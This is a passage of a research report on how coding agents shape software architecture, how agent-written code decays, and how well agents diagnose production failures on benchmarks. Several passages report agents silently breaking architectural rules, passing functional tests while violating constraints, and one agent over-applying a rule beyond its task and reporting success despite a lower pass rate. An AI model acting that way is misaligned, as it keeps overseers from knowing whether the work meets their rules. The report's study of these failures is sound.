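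The abstract's claim that wording alone produced different systems for the same task is too strong. A bot that looks up accounts does more than a bot that quotes a list, so it would need more code whoever wrote it. Konrad and colleagues concede that their prompts carried architectural expectations, and they call the exercise an illustration rather than proof. They also report only one build per prompt, so nobody can tell how much two builds from the same prompt would differ. The parts that no prompt seems to have requested are better evidence of unasked decisions. The third bot got a small database for its state and a loop limited to ten rounds, and all three bots got the same web framework, Express.

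### What an agent builds when nobody specifies a structure

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a task-management service with 25 routes (addresses at which other programs can call it). In one group of three trials, the agent received only the functional requirements. In the other, it also received a prose description of the intended architecture, in which separate services each own their data and never call one another directly. They communicate through an event bus, a shared channel on which one service announces an event and others pick it up. A second instance of Sonnet 4.6 then scored the code from 1 to 10.

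| Mark | Requirements only | With architectural guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Compliance with its constraints | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Overall | 5.08 | 8.42 |

Every trial in both groups produced all 25 routes. But none of the trials without guidance produced an event bus, and in those trials the agent put the data in one store that all the code shared.

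The overall marks make the unguided agent look worse than it was. Almost three quarters of the gap comes from the first two marks, which measure fit with an architecture that the agent had never seen. The other two marks average 7.17 without guidance and 9.00 with it, a gap of 1.83 points instead of 3.34. An automated compliance check barely distinguished the two versions, giving 96.8 per cent without guidance and 100 per cent with it, although the unguided version lacked the event bus. Canedo concludes that the agent "invents no architecture", but a shared store is also an architecture, and a reasonable one for a small program that keeps all its data in memory. In all three trials, the agent settled the structure by default, and its default was not what the architect wanted.

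The older Claude model in Cervantes and colleagues' hotel-pricing experiment kept proposing microservices, so an agent's default isn't always the simple design. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a team can't assume that an agent will lean towards either simple or elaborate structures.

Even detailed guidance left some decisions to the agents. The specification set the boundary between the services but left open how to handle a feature that crossed it. For example, when somebody comments on a task, the service has to notify the person assigned to it, but the comment service may not query the task service to find out who that is. Agents working from the prose description variously intercepted events, had the router republish them, or silently broke the rule.

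### How far wording moves an existing system

Most agents work on existing systems. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same sixty change requests for two versions of one application. The agent added each new business rule to an existing function when the application was built with Spring, a common Java framework. In the OfficeFloor version, it wrote a new function for each rule and connected it to the others.

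The agent received a bare request, a request with a paragraph asking for well-structured code, a request followed by an automated quality check, or a request that included the formula for scoring structure. In a fifth condition, a second AI agent reviewed each change. There were ten runs for each combination, or 6,000 changes in all. For each structural measure, Sagenschneider calculated how far the first four conditions moved the average result $\mu$:

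$$S = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}}{\text{mean of the four } \mu}$$

In the Spring version, the busiest file received 34 per cent of all changes with the bare request and 12 per cent with the formula, which gives a spread of 110 per cent. In the OfficeFloor version, the spread was 11 per cent. On eleven measures of where the code went, Spring's spread was between 2.7 and 10 times OfficeFloor's. On six measures of the amount of code or its complexity, the two versions varied by similar amounts. Only the AI reviewer noticeably shifted the OfficeFloor version, raising the busiest file's share from 10.6 to 15.4 per cent.

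The effect of a prompt therefore depends on the existing architecture, and a team's choice of framework also determines how much later prompts can rearrange. However, Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor and selected the eleven measures. Across all 200 measures in the study, the median ratio was only 1.38. Better structure also came with less reliable behaviour. With the formula, the Spring version passed every test accumulated so far at 3.3 per cent of the late checkpoints, compared with 26.7 per cent for the bare request. Nearly every new rule worked when the agent added it, so most of the failures came from damage to earlier rules.

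### Rules that people write beforehand

A team can take a decision back by making it before the agent starts. Developers do this in context files, plain-text instructions such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. The shop's file might say that only the payment service may store money balances, and that nobody may add a database without an accepted ADR. If only people may edit the file, as at one focus-group participant's company, these decisions stay with people. Participants also use ADRs to give agents earlier decisions that would otherwise be lost between sessions. But an ADR that an agent writes after choosing a database returns the decision to a person only if somebody can still reject the choice.

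People have to write the rules, which means foreseeing the question. One participant called gathering context for agents a "tedious job". The rules can also make the agent's task harder. Canedo cites an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which adding architectural constraints lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points over 80 tasks. The specification's format matters for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash built a third of the routes from a prose specification and all of them from interface definitions written as code, while Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with all five formats.

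The rules also have to match the system. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. The files contained 41,090 claims about where folders and files are, and they estimate that only 2.2 per cent of these were wrong, compared with 3.5 per cent for READMEs, the introductory files written for people.

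Rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts did worse. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18 per cent) were already false when written, and nearly all of these stayed false. The true share is probably higher, since the automated checker had missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One file forbade a JavaScript component library that the team said it was removing, but the code still contained 132 imports of it. Such rules describe the architecture a team wants. A new colleague who noticed the contradiction could ask about it, but an agent just gets the rule and many counterexamples.

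Agents didn't break these rules often. Among 7,480 later commits (saved changes) that could have broken one, Ghimire and Damian confirmed 14 that did. The rate was 0.29 per cent for commits with traces of an agent and 0.16 per cent for the rest, but with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. The study covers only written rules, so it can't show how often agents make decisions that no rule covers.

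Konrad and colleagues suggest checking the rules automatically. A program could compare the dependencies in new code with the declared rules and block any change that adds a database until a person has reviewed it. This works only for rules that a program can test, and Ghimire and Damian could check only 176 of the 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule.

### Drafts that people sign

Another approach lets the agent write the design but not put it into effect. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) describe the Agentic Software Architecture Workflow, which they tested in a large industrial software organisation. An agent drafts architecture documents from the existing system model, a catalogue of all components, and a template. For each design decision, it must name at least one alternative and explain why it was rejected. It must also visibly mark where information is missing.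 The agent never commits to the main branch, which holds the official version of the documents. Before a draft can be added there, the architect responsible for the document and a chief architect or system owner must both sign it.

The researchers had the agent regenerate 13 existing documents from their original inputs. The median quality score rose from 67 to 89 per cent. Part of the gain came from better templates and richer inputs, and the scoring model belonged to the same family as the models that wrote the documents. The scores measured whether a document was complete, consistent and traceable to its requirements, not whether the design was good.

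Setting up the catalogue and system model took several months. After that, drafting took minutes, but people had to spend more time checking. Thirteen practitioners tried the workflow and were interviewed. One estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft would take at least a day. Another used to review whether a solution would work in production and now checked "whether the arrow is correct". This change is worrying because a person can approve a correct diagram without having considered the decision it shows. One draft described the wrong component. Nine practitioners found or suspected at least one error, and the four who didn't lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review it. Eleven of the 13 considered it unacceptable to use a draft that no person had reviewed.

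A-SAW covers documents, so it would catch the gift-card decision only if the shop required an approved document before the agent wrote any code. Few teams would accept a day of review for small features.

### Questions before the code

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that asks developers about choices a coding agent would otherwise make silently. The developer enters a goal, and Aporia responds with yes-or-no questions, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. It saves the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and, for each answer, writes tests that the finished code should pass. For example, a developer who wants to restrict access to papers in a conference system has to say whether authors may see who reviewed the papers. An ordinary agent might mention that choice in one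 line of a long plan, or not at all.

Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, each did one 25-minute task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, both running on the same model. Afterwards, without access to the code, they described how their programs behaved, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the code. The code contradicted 12.1 per cent of the described behaviours with Claude Code and 4.7 per cent with Aporia. In one mismatch, a programmer believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the papers' PDF files. Programmers also made about three times as many active decisions with Aporia, though the researchers had to judge what counted as a decision in the Claude Code chats.

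This required the programmers to answer questions, some of which they found irrelevant or obvious. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, which means a person approved the agent's choice without much thought. Most programmers didn't read the tests closely, and three had trouble changing direction after committing to a goal. However, the programmers did not report a significantly higher mental load than with Claude Code.

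For architecture, the bigger limitation is that Aporia handles only decisions with testable behaviour. Paying with a gift card looks the same to a customer whether the balance is stored in the checkout or the payment service, so tests of this kind wouldn't reveal the difference. The tool also depends on the agent to ask the right questions, since programmers can add only the decisions they have thought of.

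### Who decides when a harness guides the agent

Rules files, automated checks and approval gates are all part of the harness, the equipment around a model that instructs, limits and checks it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the current use of the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. Van Heesch and colleagues report an argument that whoever builds the harness makes the architecture, because if an agent writes most of the code, people are left with only the choices they build into the agent's instructions and checks.

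In Canedo's experiment, the same model built a shared store when it had no architectural guidance, and separate services with an event bus when the guidance required them. The person who wrote the guidance therefore decided the main structure, although the agent wrote the code.

But this claim depends on what counts as the harness. Van Heesch and colleagues mean the knowledge, standards and checks that a company supplies. *Harness Engineering* counts everything except the model, including the loop the agent works in and the tools it can use. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Claude Code's documentation, which calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. On this wider definition, the vendor builds much of the harness, including the defaults that apply when a team has written no rules. The claim would then make Anthropic a co-architect of the shop's payment system,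 even though Anthropic knows nothing about the shop.

The harness also leaves many decisions open under either definition. Training data influences what a model does in cases the rules don't cover, such as the comment notifications in Canedo's experiment. Existing code matters too, since Sagenschneider's prompts rearranged one version of the application and hardly changed the other. It is more defensible to say that the builder of the harness decides the cases the rules cover, provided that the agent follows the rules and something checks the result.

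Agents may also write the rules they later follow. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, a quarter of the context files were first added in commits with visible traces of an agent. These traces don't show how much of the text the agent wrote or how carefully anyone read it. If an agent puts gift-card balances in the checkout and then describes that arrangement in a context file, a developer who accepts the file without reading it turns the agent's guess into a rule for every later session.

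## Finding where a system's complexity lies

Most systems have parts that developers avoid changing. Before a team can hand those parts to an agent or write rules for them, it has to find out what makes them difficult. The problem itself may be hard, or the solution may be badly built. Code that is easy to read can also be hard to change because other parts of the system repeat the same decision.

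### Difficulty from the problem and from the design

Fred Brooks named the first two cases. Essential complexity belongs to the problem, and accidental complexity comes from a particular solution. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) recounts Brooks's 1987 argument that no single technology removes the essential difficulty of software. He traced this difficulty to four properties: software is complex, has to conform to outside demands, is under constant pressure to change, and is invisible.

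Suppose the online shop delivers orders over €50 free, except that the limit differs between countries and furniture never counts. Any program that charges correctly for delivery has to handle these exceptions, so this complexity is essential. If five parts of the program each calculate the fee separately, four of those calculations are accidental complexity.

Essential complexity can disappear when requirements change. If a manager drops the furniture exception, developers can delete its code. Accidental complexity can be a deliberate choice. The network call between checkout and payments is accidental, since no customer asked for it, but the shop accepted it in exchange for faster releases. Brooks's distinction is most useful for working out who could remove a difficulty. Developers can merge the five calculations themselves, but only the managers can simplify the delivery policy.

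### One rule in two designs

In 1972, David Parnas proposed information hiding, a principle for limiting how far a change spreads. Each module hides a design decision from the others, preferably one that is likely to change. Other modules request results through an interface, which stays fixed when the hidden decision changes.

Five of the shop's modules need the delivery fee. The checkout shows it, payments charges it, invoicing prints it, refunds returns it, and the email module sends it to the customer. In one design, a sixth module called pricing calculates the fee and the other five get it from there. In the other, each of the five calculates the fee itself. The managers now raise the limit from €50 to €60.

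| | Pricing calculates the fee | Five modules each calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Modules that developers must edit | 1 | 5 |
| Dependencies between modules for this rule | 5 | 0 |
| Modules that use a wrong fee after one coding mistake | 5 | 1 |

A tool that counts dependencies would rate the second design as more loosely connected, although it needs five times as many edits. The five calculations don't call one another, so nothing in the dependency graph links them. If an agent updates four modules and misses the one for refunds, the shop refunds the wrong amount and the graph doesn't change.

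The count still shows developers that a mistake in pricing reaches five modules at once, and which modules to test if the interface changes. But it treats all dependencies alike, even though a rule that the marketing team revises every month creates a lot of work and a date library that never changes creates almost none. Tools also miss some dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten dependency checkers reported, on average, 77 per cent of the dependencies in the test code.

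Information hiding also relies on a guess about what will change. The architect prepared for a new value of the €60 limit but didn't prepare for a change in what counts towards it. Suppose pricing's interface accepts only the list of goods and the country, and the managers decide that gift card payments don't count towards the limit. Pricing then has to know how the customer paid, and all five callers have to supply that information. The change touches six modules, one more than in the design with separate calculations.

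### What AI can find and what people still judge

An agent that can read the code can list its dependencies, search for duplicated calculations, and propose a pricing module along with the edits it would need. It will probably do some of these tasks better than others. *Beyond Strict Rules*, a 2026 paper, tested how well language models detect code smells, which are signs of poor structure. Results were good for some smells, but all the models struggled with "shotgun surgery", the problem in the shop's second design, where one change requires edits in many places. The paper attributes this to the relevant code being scattered across modules, which means a model has to reason about the whole system. An agent should find five copies of the same text more easily than five calculations that reach the same fee in different ways.

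Once the team has found the calculations, it can accept them if the delivery policy hardly ever changes, remove them by creating the pricing module, or contain them by adding a test that compares the five results and fails when they differ. The choice depends on how often the managers expect to revise the policy, what a wrong refund costs, and whether five teams are willing to wait for whoever owns pricing. An agent can use the code's history to estimate how often the policy will change, but the history won't include the managers' plans for next year.

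Structural measurements don't settle it either. Larry Tesler's law of conservation of complexity, from around 1984, holds that an application has a certain amount of complexity that designers can move but not remove. Sagenschneider tested this in the experiment with Spring and OfficeFloor. The total complexity of the finished program varied by only 7 to 20 per cent across all combinations of version and instruction, depending on the measure, while its placement varied far more in Spring. Although both versions ended at about 650 on one standard measure with the bare request, the same sixty changes added 305 points to OfficeFloor, which had started lower, and 248 to Spring.

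Code spread over many small units mostly did better on Sagenschneider's structural scores, but concentrated code did better on comprehension, cost and time. A team that asks an agent to "improve the structure" therefore leaves open the important choice between the two. People also tolerate a lot of disorder. In an industrial study cited by Ghimire and Damian, fewer than half of the architecture violations that a tool detected were gone four months later, and architects often changed the architecture model instead of the code.

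### What happens to the code when agents keep changing it

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared changes in these projects after adoption with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects without Cursor. In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines of code, but the gain disappeared after two months. The effects on quality lasted, with total code complexity rising by 41.6 per cent relative to the comparison projects and warnings from an automated code checker rising by 30.3 per cent.

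Much of this increase came from the growth of the code. Among projects growing in similar ways, those that adopted Cursor still had about 9 per cent more complexity, but not significantly more warnings. He and colleagues also estimate that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines that developers add later by 64.5 per cent. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the speed gained from Cursor, so they suspect that many developers stopped using it. They identified adopters by their configuration files and don't know how much of the code Cursor wrote.

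*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without human developers on 36 programming problems with a total of 196 steps. At each step, the agent received a new requirement and the code it had written so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent can add these languages without rewriting its tool if it hid the choice of language behind an interface instead of scattering Python details through the code.

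Their main measure of decay, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function $f$, and the function's lines of source code (SLOC):

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\cdot\sqrt{SLOC(f)} \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of all functions with } CC > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

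Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12, 100 lines and a mass of 120, and four functions that each have a CC of 3, 25 lines and a mass of 15. Its erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. If an agent splits the large function into small ones, erosion drops to zero, even if the pieces end up in different modules that constantly call one another. The measure therefore detects complex functions but not coupling, the degree to which parts depend on each other.

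Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 per cent of the histories of 473 human-maintained Python projects. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7 over a run. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, with an identical pair of branches for each of seven options. No agent passed every test for any of the 36 problems.

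The table gives results for two families of models. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns.

| Who wrote the code | Steps with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bloated code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
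| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Human-maintained projects | not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

With the instruction to avoid bloat, GPT-5.5 produced less erosion than the human average, but it passed all tests at fewer steps. For most models, the instruction made the initial code cleaner but didn't slow its decay. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish. The human figures are only a rough comparison, because the human projects range from hobby programs to large frameworks, while every agent started from an empty folder.

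*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) reports that more capable models write more bloated and coupled code, that the volume of code predicts structural decay almost perfectly, and that neither correct behaviour nor detailed prompts prevent the decay. The Claude models in the table fit this pattern, at least for bloat. But the OpenAI models' verbosity fell with each release while the share of steps they solved mostly rose, so the link between capability and bloat evidently doesn't hold for every developer's models. GPT-5.5 may still write highly coupled code, which erosion and verbosity wouldn't show.

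In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) studied the connections between parts of a system by comparing 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects, from six months before adoption to six months after. They counted four architectural smells: circular dependencies, packages that depend on less stable ones, hubs with many connections in both directions, and oversized components. Adopters' code grew by 12.8 per cent relative to the comparison projects, but the number of smells rose by only 1.1 per cent, which could easily be chance. Because the code grew faster than the number of smells, smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7 per cent, which Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading as an improvement.

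The finding of no change is weaker than it sounds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent. Circular dependencies dominate the count, averaging 333 per project against fewer than 10 for any other type. The analysis tool ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, so the study left them out. The shop's five delivery calculations wouldn't count as a smell, because no dependencies connect them.

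### Why the findings are compatible

An agent can make a function far more tangled without adding a dependency between modules. Complexity can therefore rise inside the modules, as it did in He and colleagues' study and in SlopCodeBench, while the connections between modules barely change. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this explanation but haven't tested it.

The age of the projects probably matters too. The Java projects were about six years old on average and had some 45,000 lines of code, so an agent had plenty of existing structure to imitate. Half of the Cursor projects were under 18 months old, and SlopCodeBench's agents had only their own code to imitate. One participant in the session run by van Heesch and colleagues writes the first one or two features by hand, because teaching an agent what the code should look like takes too long otherwise. If imitation explains the Java result,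 that result is little reassurance for a team starting a new system with agents.

Other results concern how well an agent does within one task. In the experiment by Dente and colleagues, architectural constraints such as required layers lowered the share of tests passed by an average of 27 percentage points according to Ghimire and Damian, or 30 according to Canedo. This shows that agents find it harder to write working code when they also have to follow a required structure. It doesn't show that their code decays, so it doesn't conflict with Larsen and Moghaddam's result.

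Agents can also pass functional tests while ignoring the system's structure. *SWE-Gate* (2026) checked repairs by four models against both functional tests and a constraint that a code reviewer might impose. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34 per cent) broke the constraint. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than average, with 29.5 per cent of its passing repairs breaking the constraint.

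How much a constraint reduces an agent's performance also depends on how the agent interprets it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a rules file lowered one agent's pass rate by a third, while the pass rates of the other three changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The file included a rule about idempotency keys, which let a program recognise a repeated request. The affected agent applied this rule to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned. The file's wording allowed that interpretation, and the agent reported success.

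The evidence on recent models is mixed. He and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before any of the models in the table. GPT-5.5 writes cleaner code than its predecessors but still breaks constraints in more than a quarter of its working repairs. We can't predict the Java projects' architecture after three years from their first six months, and the researchers recommend looking again after at least twelve months.

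### Boundaries as a way to save attention

Agents write more code than people can read closely. Information hiding helps people decide which parts to skip. If a pricing module has a clear interface and good tests, a developer can check its inputs and the fee it returns, and leave the interior to the agent. The team can then focus on the interfaces between modules.

If Larsen and Moghaddam's explanation is right, agents mostly create the less dangerous kind of mess. If a tangled module's boundary is intact, a team can have an agent rewrite the module without disturbing the others. Until then, somebody has to keep changing the tangled code, and agents may struggle with it too. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a step more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, and the share of steps that passed all core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent. Later steps may also have been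 harder, so the decay of the code probably explains only part of this.

The bigger weakness is that failures often cross module boundaries. In the payment outage described at the start of this report, the payment service's cache filled the memory, calls slowed down, and the checkout kept resending them. Resending an unanswered call is reasonable, and an interface that describes only payment requests and replies contains nothing about memory, so a reviewer who read it could have approved both modules. In production, though, each module's behaviour affected the load on the other.

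The shop can put some of this into the interface by stating how long a payment call may take, how often a caller may retry, and how the payment module behaves when overloaded. Each promise makes the module safer to use without reading its code, but the payment team can no longer change that behavior on its own. Someone also has to foresee which promises will matter. Nobody had thought of the cache, so an engineer investigating the outage has to read the code of both modules, and if an agent wrote that code, perhaps no person has ever read it.

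## Tracing a production failure to its cause

When the payment service fails because its cache has no size limit, the engineer on call sees only an alert that checkout is too slow. The engineer has to work back from that alert to a cause the shop can change.

Suppose the payment team began releasing a new version at 14:00, and it has reached eight of the ten payment servers when the alert fires at 14:50. The chain of events comes from Zhao and colleagues' survey, but the times and measurements are invented.

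The engineer can consult telemetry and change records. Telemetry consists of logs, which are messages that programs write as they run; metrics, which are numbers measured at intervals, such as the memory in use; and traces, which follow one request through the services it touches and give the time spent in each. Change records list releases and new settings. All of these have gaps. Zhao and colleagues point out that systems often keep only a sample of traces, that clocks on different servers disagree, and that some logs are missing. Metrics are often averages, and a one-minute average can hide a two-second pause.

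### Finding an observation that separates the explanations

The engineer starts with explanations that would all produce the alert, and works out what else each one predicts.

| Explanation | Orders per minute | Payment servers that respond slowly | Memory in the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rush of customers | Far above normal | All ten | Higher on all servers |
| A slow database | Normal | All ten | Roughly level |
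| A slow network between checkout and payments | Normal | None, if timed inside the payment service | Roughly level |
| A cache without a limit in the new release | Normal | Only the eight with the new version | Climbing since 14:00 on those eight |

The latency graph fits every row, so studying it for longer won't help. The number of payment calls is little better, because checkout resends unanswered calls whatever the reason for the delay. If each call goes unanswered with probability $p$ and checkout resends it up to three times, the average number of calls per purchase is

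$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3$$

This comes to 1.1 calls when $p$ is 0.1 and almost 3 when $p$ is 0.8. An engineer who sees payment calls triple could easily conclude that the shop has three times as many customers. Counting orders instead of calls rules that out. The outage also gets worse by itself, since the extra calls slow the payment service further, which raises $p$ and leads to even more calls.

Comparing the two versions is more useful still. In terms of probability, an observation changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely each one makes it:

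$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{release})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{database})}$$

Suppose the engineer considers the release and the database equally likely causes, then finds that only the servers with the new version are slow. If the probability of seeing this is perhaps 0.9 when the release is at fault and 0.05 when the database is, the odds go from 1:1 to 18:1 for the release. High latency is about equally likely under both explanations, so it barely changes the odds. Few engineers do this calculation during an outage, but it explains why a good investigator picks the query whose answer would differ most between the remaining explanations.

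The comparison points to the release but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. To explain the failure, the engineer has to check each link between cause and effect. Memory use on the eight servers has climbed since 14:00. From 14:40, their logs show pauses of about two seconds while the program reclaims memory, and traces show that the slow calls occurred during those pauses. The new version's code contains a cache from which nothing is ever removed. Retries can also fill up memory, but they can't have started this problem because memory use had been climbing for forty minutes before the retries increased.

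How far an investigation should go depends on what the team wants to do. The version comparison may justify a rollback, but repairing the code requires the whole chain. An investigation can reasonably stop when no further query is likely to change the next step. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent record observed facts, each with its source and time, separately from inferences and from remaining checks that could distinguish between the explanations. A person who takes over can then see which links nobody has tested.

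### Gathering evidence and choosing what to ignore

Agents can search far more telemetry in a few minutes than an engineer can, and line up events from different sources. They can also read code that no one on the team knows. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, tested five leading models on failures in a demonstration shop application and found that taking away the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

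Collecting more data can make a diagnosis worse. Shan and Ratchford's *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* describes a site reliability engineer (SRE) agent from Datadog, a monitoring software company. An early version ran many queries and had a model summarise the results. In one incident, a system that passes messages between programs had fallen behind because it was slow to save its position in the queue. One of the agent's 12 queries showed this, but others returned alarming errors from a different service, and the model's summary gave the wrong cause.

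The current version forms hypotheses, runs queries to test each one, and breaks a hypothesis into narrower ones when the evidence supports it. According to Shan and Ratchford, it reduces the time to resolve incidents by "up to 95%". That figure is a vendor's best case, with no account of how it was measured.

In *EviRCA* (2026), ordinary code follows fixed rules to detect anomalies and extract evidence, and a language model does only the final reasoning. The paper argues that letting a model explore raw telemetry freely is costly and unstable. If this is right, some of the evidence gathering that people credit to agents doesn't need a language model.

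### How often agents name the right cause

To test agents on root-cause analysis (RCA), researchers use failures whose causes they already know. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with over 68 gigabytes of telemetry. Huang, Lyu and colleagues ran newer models on it in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026). *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 cases and adds labels for how each failure spread.

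Other benchmarks use demonstration applications in which researchers deliberately cause faults. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 cases from OnlineBoutique, a shop with 11 services, and TrainTicket, a railway booking system with 41. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 investigations of 500 cases from the benchmark RCABench. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) covers incidents on Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many servers.

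| Benchmark | What the agent has to name | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, January 2025, Microsoft | Root cause, from stored telemetry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best) | 11.34% |
| OpenRCA, 2026, Huang and colleagues | The same | GLM-5.2 (best of four) | 46.1% |
| OpenRCA 2.0, Fang and colleagues | The exact set of root causes | Average of 11 models | 20.7% |
| RCABench, Lu and colleagues | A service where the fault began | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (best of two) | 90.0% |
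| Cloud-OpsBench, OnlineBoutique, Wang and colleagues | Faulty component and type of fault | GLM-5.1 (best of 11) | 78% |
| Cloud-OpsBench, TrainTicket, Wang and colleagues | The same | GPT-5 (best of 11) | 68% |
| ORCA-Bench, medium difficulty, Gong and colleagues | Every root cause | Best of five | 25.3% |
| ORCA-Bench, vague reports, Gong and colleagues | Root cause | Best of five | 10% |
| ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis and IBM | Components where the fault began | Leading models | Below 50% |

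The scores range from 10 to 90 per cent largely because the tasks differ. In RCABench, the agent names one service and gets full credit if the fault began there. In Cloud-OpsBench, it also has to pick the type of fault from a list. The hardest ORCA-Bench tasks begin with only a report that users are having trouble with the site. A claim that an agent "finds the root cause 90 per cent of the time" can't be interpreted without a description of the task.

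Scores on OpenRCA have risen. Microsoft's own RCA-Agent had the best score in January 2025, and that result still led the leaderboard in September. With GPT-5.5, the same agent reached 31.8 per cent in Huang and colleagues' tests, so newer models probably account for much of the gain. GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 44.9 per cent, in OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, where GLM-5.2 did slightly better. Neither Codex score is necessarily the record, since *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes another system, RCAFlow, as having the strongest previously published result.

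Huang and colleagues conclude that general coding agents now often beat agents built for diagnosis. On OpenRCA alone, the general agent did better with two models (GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2) and RCA-Agent did better with the other two (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4). The general agents lead overall because RCA-Agent, which Microsoft designed for OpenRCA, averaged only 5.1 per cent on a second benchmark. Lu and colleagues' results support the claim more strongly. With the same model, the four general agents in their study named the right service in 65 to 80 per cent of cases, and the five specialised ones in 43 to 53 per cent.

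Average scores also hide how poorly models do on cases like the payment failure. Wang and colleagues class memory leaks in application code as hard, along with slow networks and overloaded processors. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88 per cent of the easy cases and none of the hard ones, and the best model on the hard cases solved 29 per cent. The easy faults mostly produce an explicit message about the problem, such as a missing password or a program that can't start, whereas many hard faults cause similar slowdowns.

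AI agents can also fail more often when the fault is further from the alert. In Lu and colleagues' study, Claude Code running on Qwen3.5-Plus succeeded in 89.5 per cent of cases when the fault was two steps from the alert and in 57.1 per cent when it was five steps away. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 21 five-step cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a different agent, showed no such decline, so stronger models may well overcome this problem.

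### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the payment service correctly and still misunderstand the outage. Lu and colleagues measured this by comparing the agent's account of how the fault spread with the true one. They scored the services it named and the links it drew between them with the same formula, where $A$ is the agent's set and $T$ is the true set:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap T|}{|A| + |T|}$$

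Suppose the slowdown spread from payments to checkout and then to the website. An agent might list all three services but reverse the arrows, as if a rush of visitors had overwhelmed checkout and then payments. It would score 1 for services and 0 for links.

Real agents made milder versions of this mistake. With Qwen3.5-Plus, an agent called ThinkDepth.ai identified the source of the fault with 79.2 per cent accuracy. When it named the right service, its scores averaged 0.83 for services and 0.66 for links. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy to 90.0 per cent, but its account of how the fault spread was no better, with scores of 0.82 and 0.67.

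Fang and colleagues found a similar gap. On average, the 11 models named at least one correct service in 76.0 per cent of cases, but they also connected it to the symptom by a path the researchers had verified in only 61.5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues looked at what agents had actually observed. For each case, they worked out which facts an investigator must establish before the diagnosis counts as confirmed. In one case, OnlineBoutique's currency service got no requests because a routing rule looked for servers with two labels and the servers had only one of them. The agent must see that the service has no servers to send requests to ($M_1$). It must then see either the configuration file, which contains both the rule and the labels ($M_4$), or the rule ($M_2$) and the labels ($M_3$) separately:

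$$M_1 \wedge [M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)]$$

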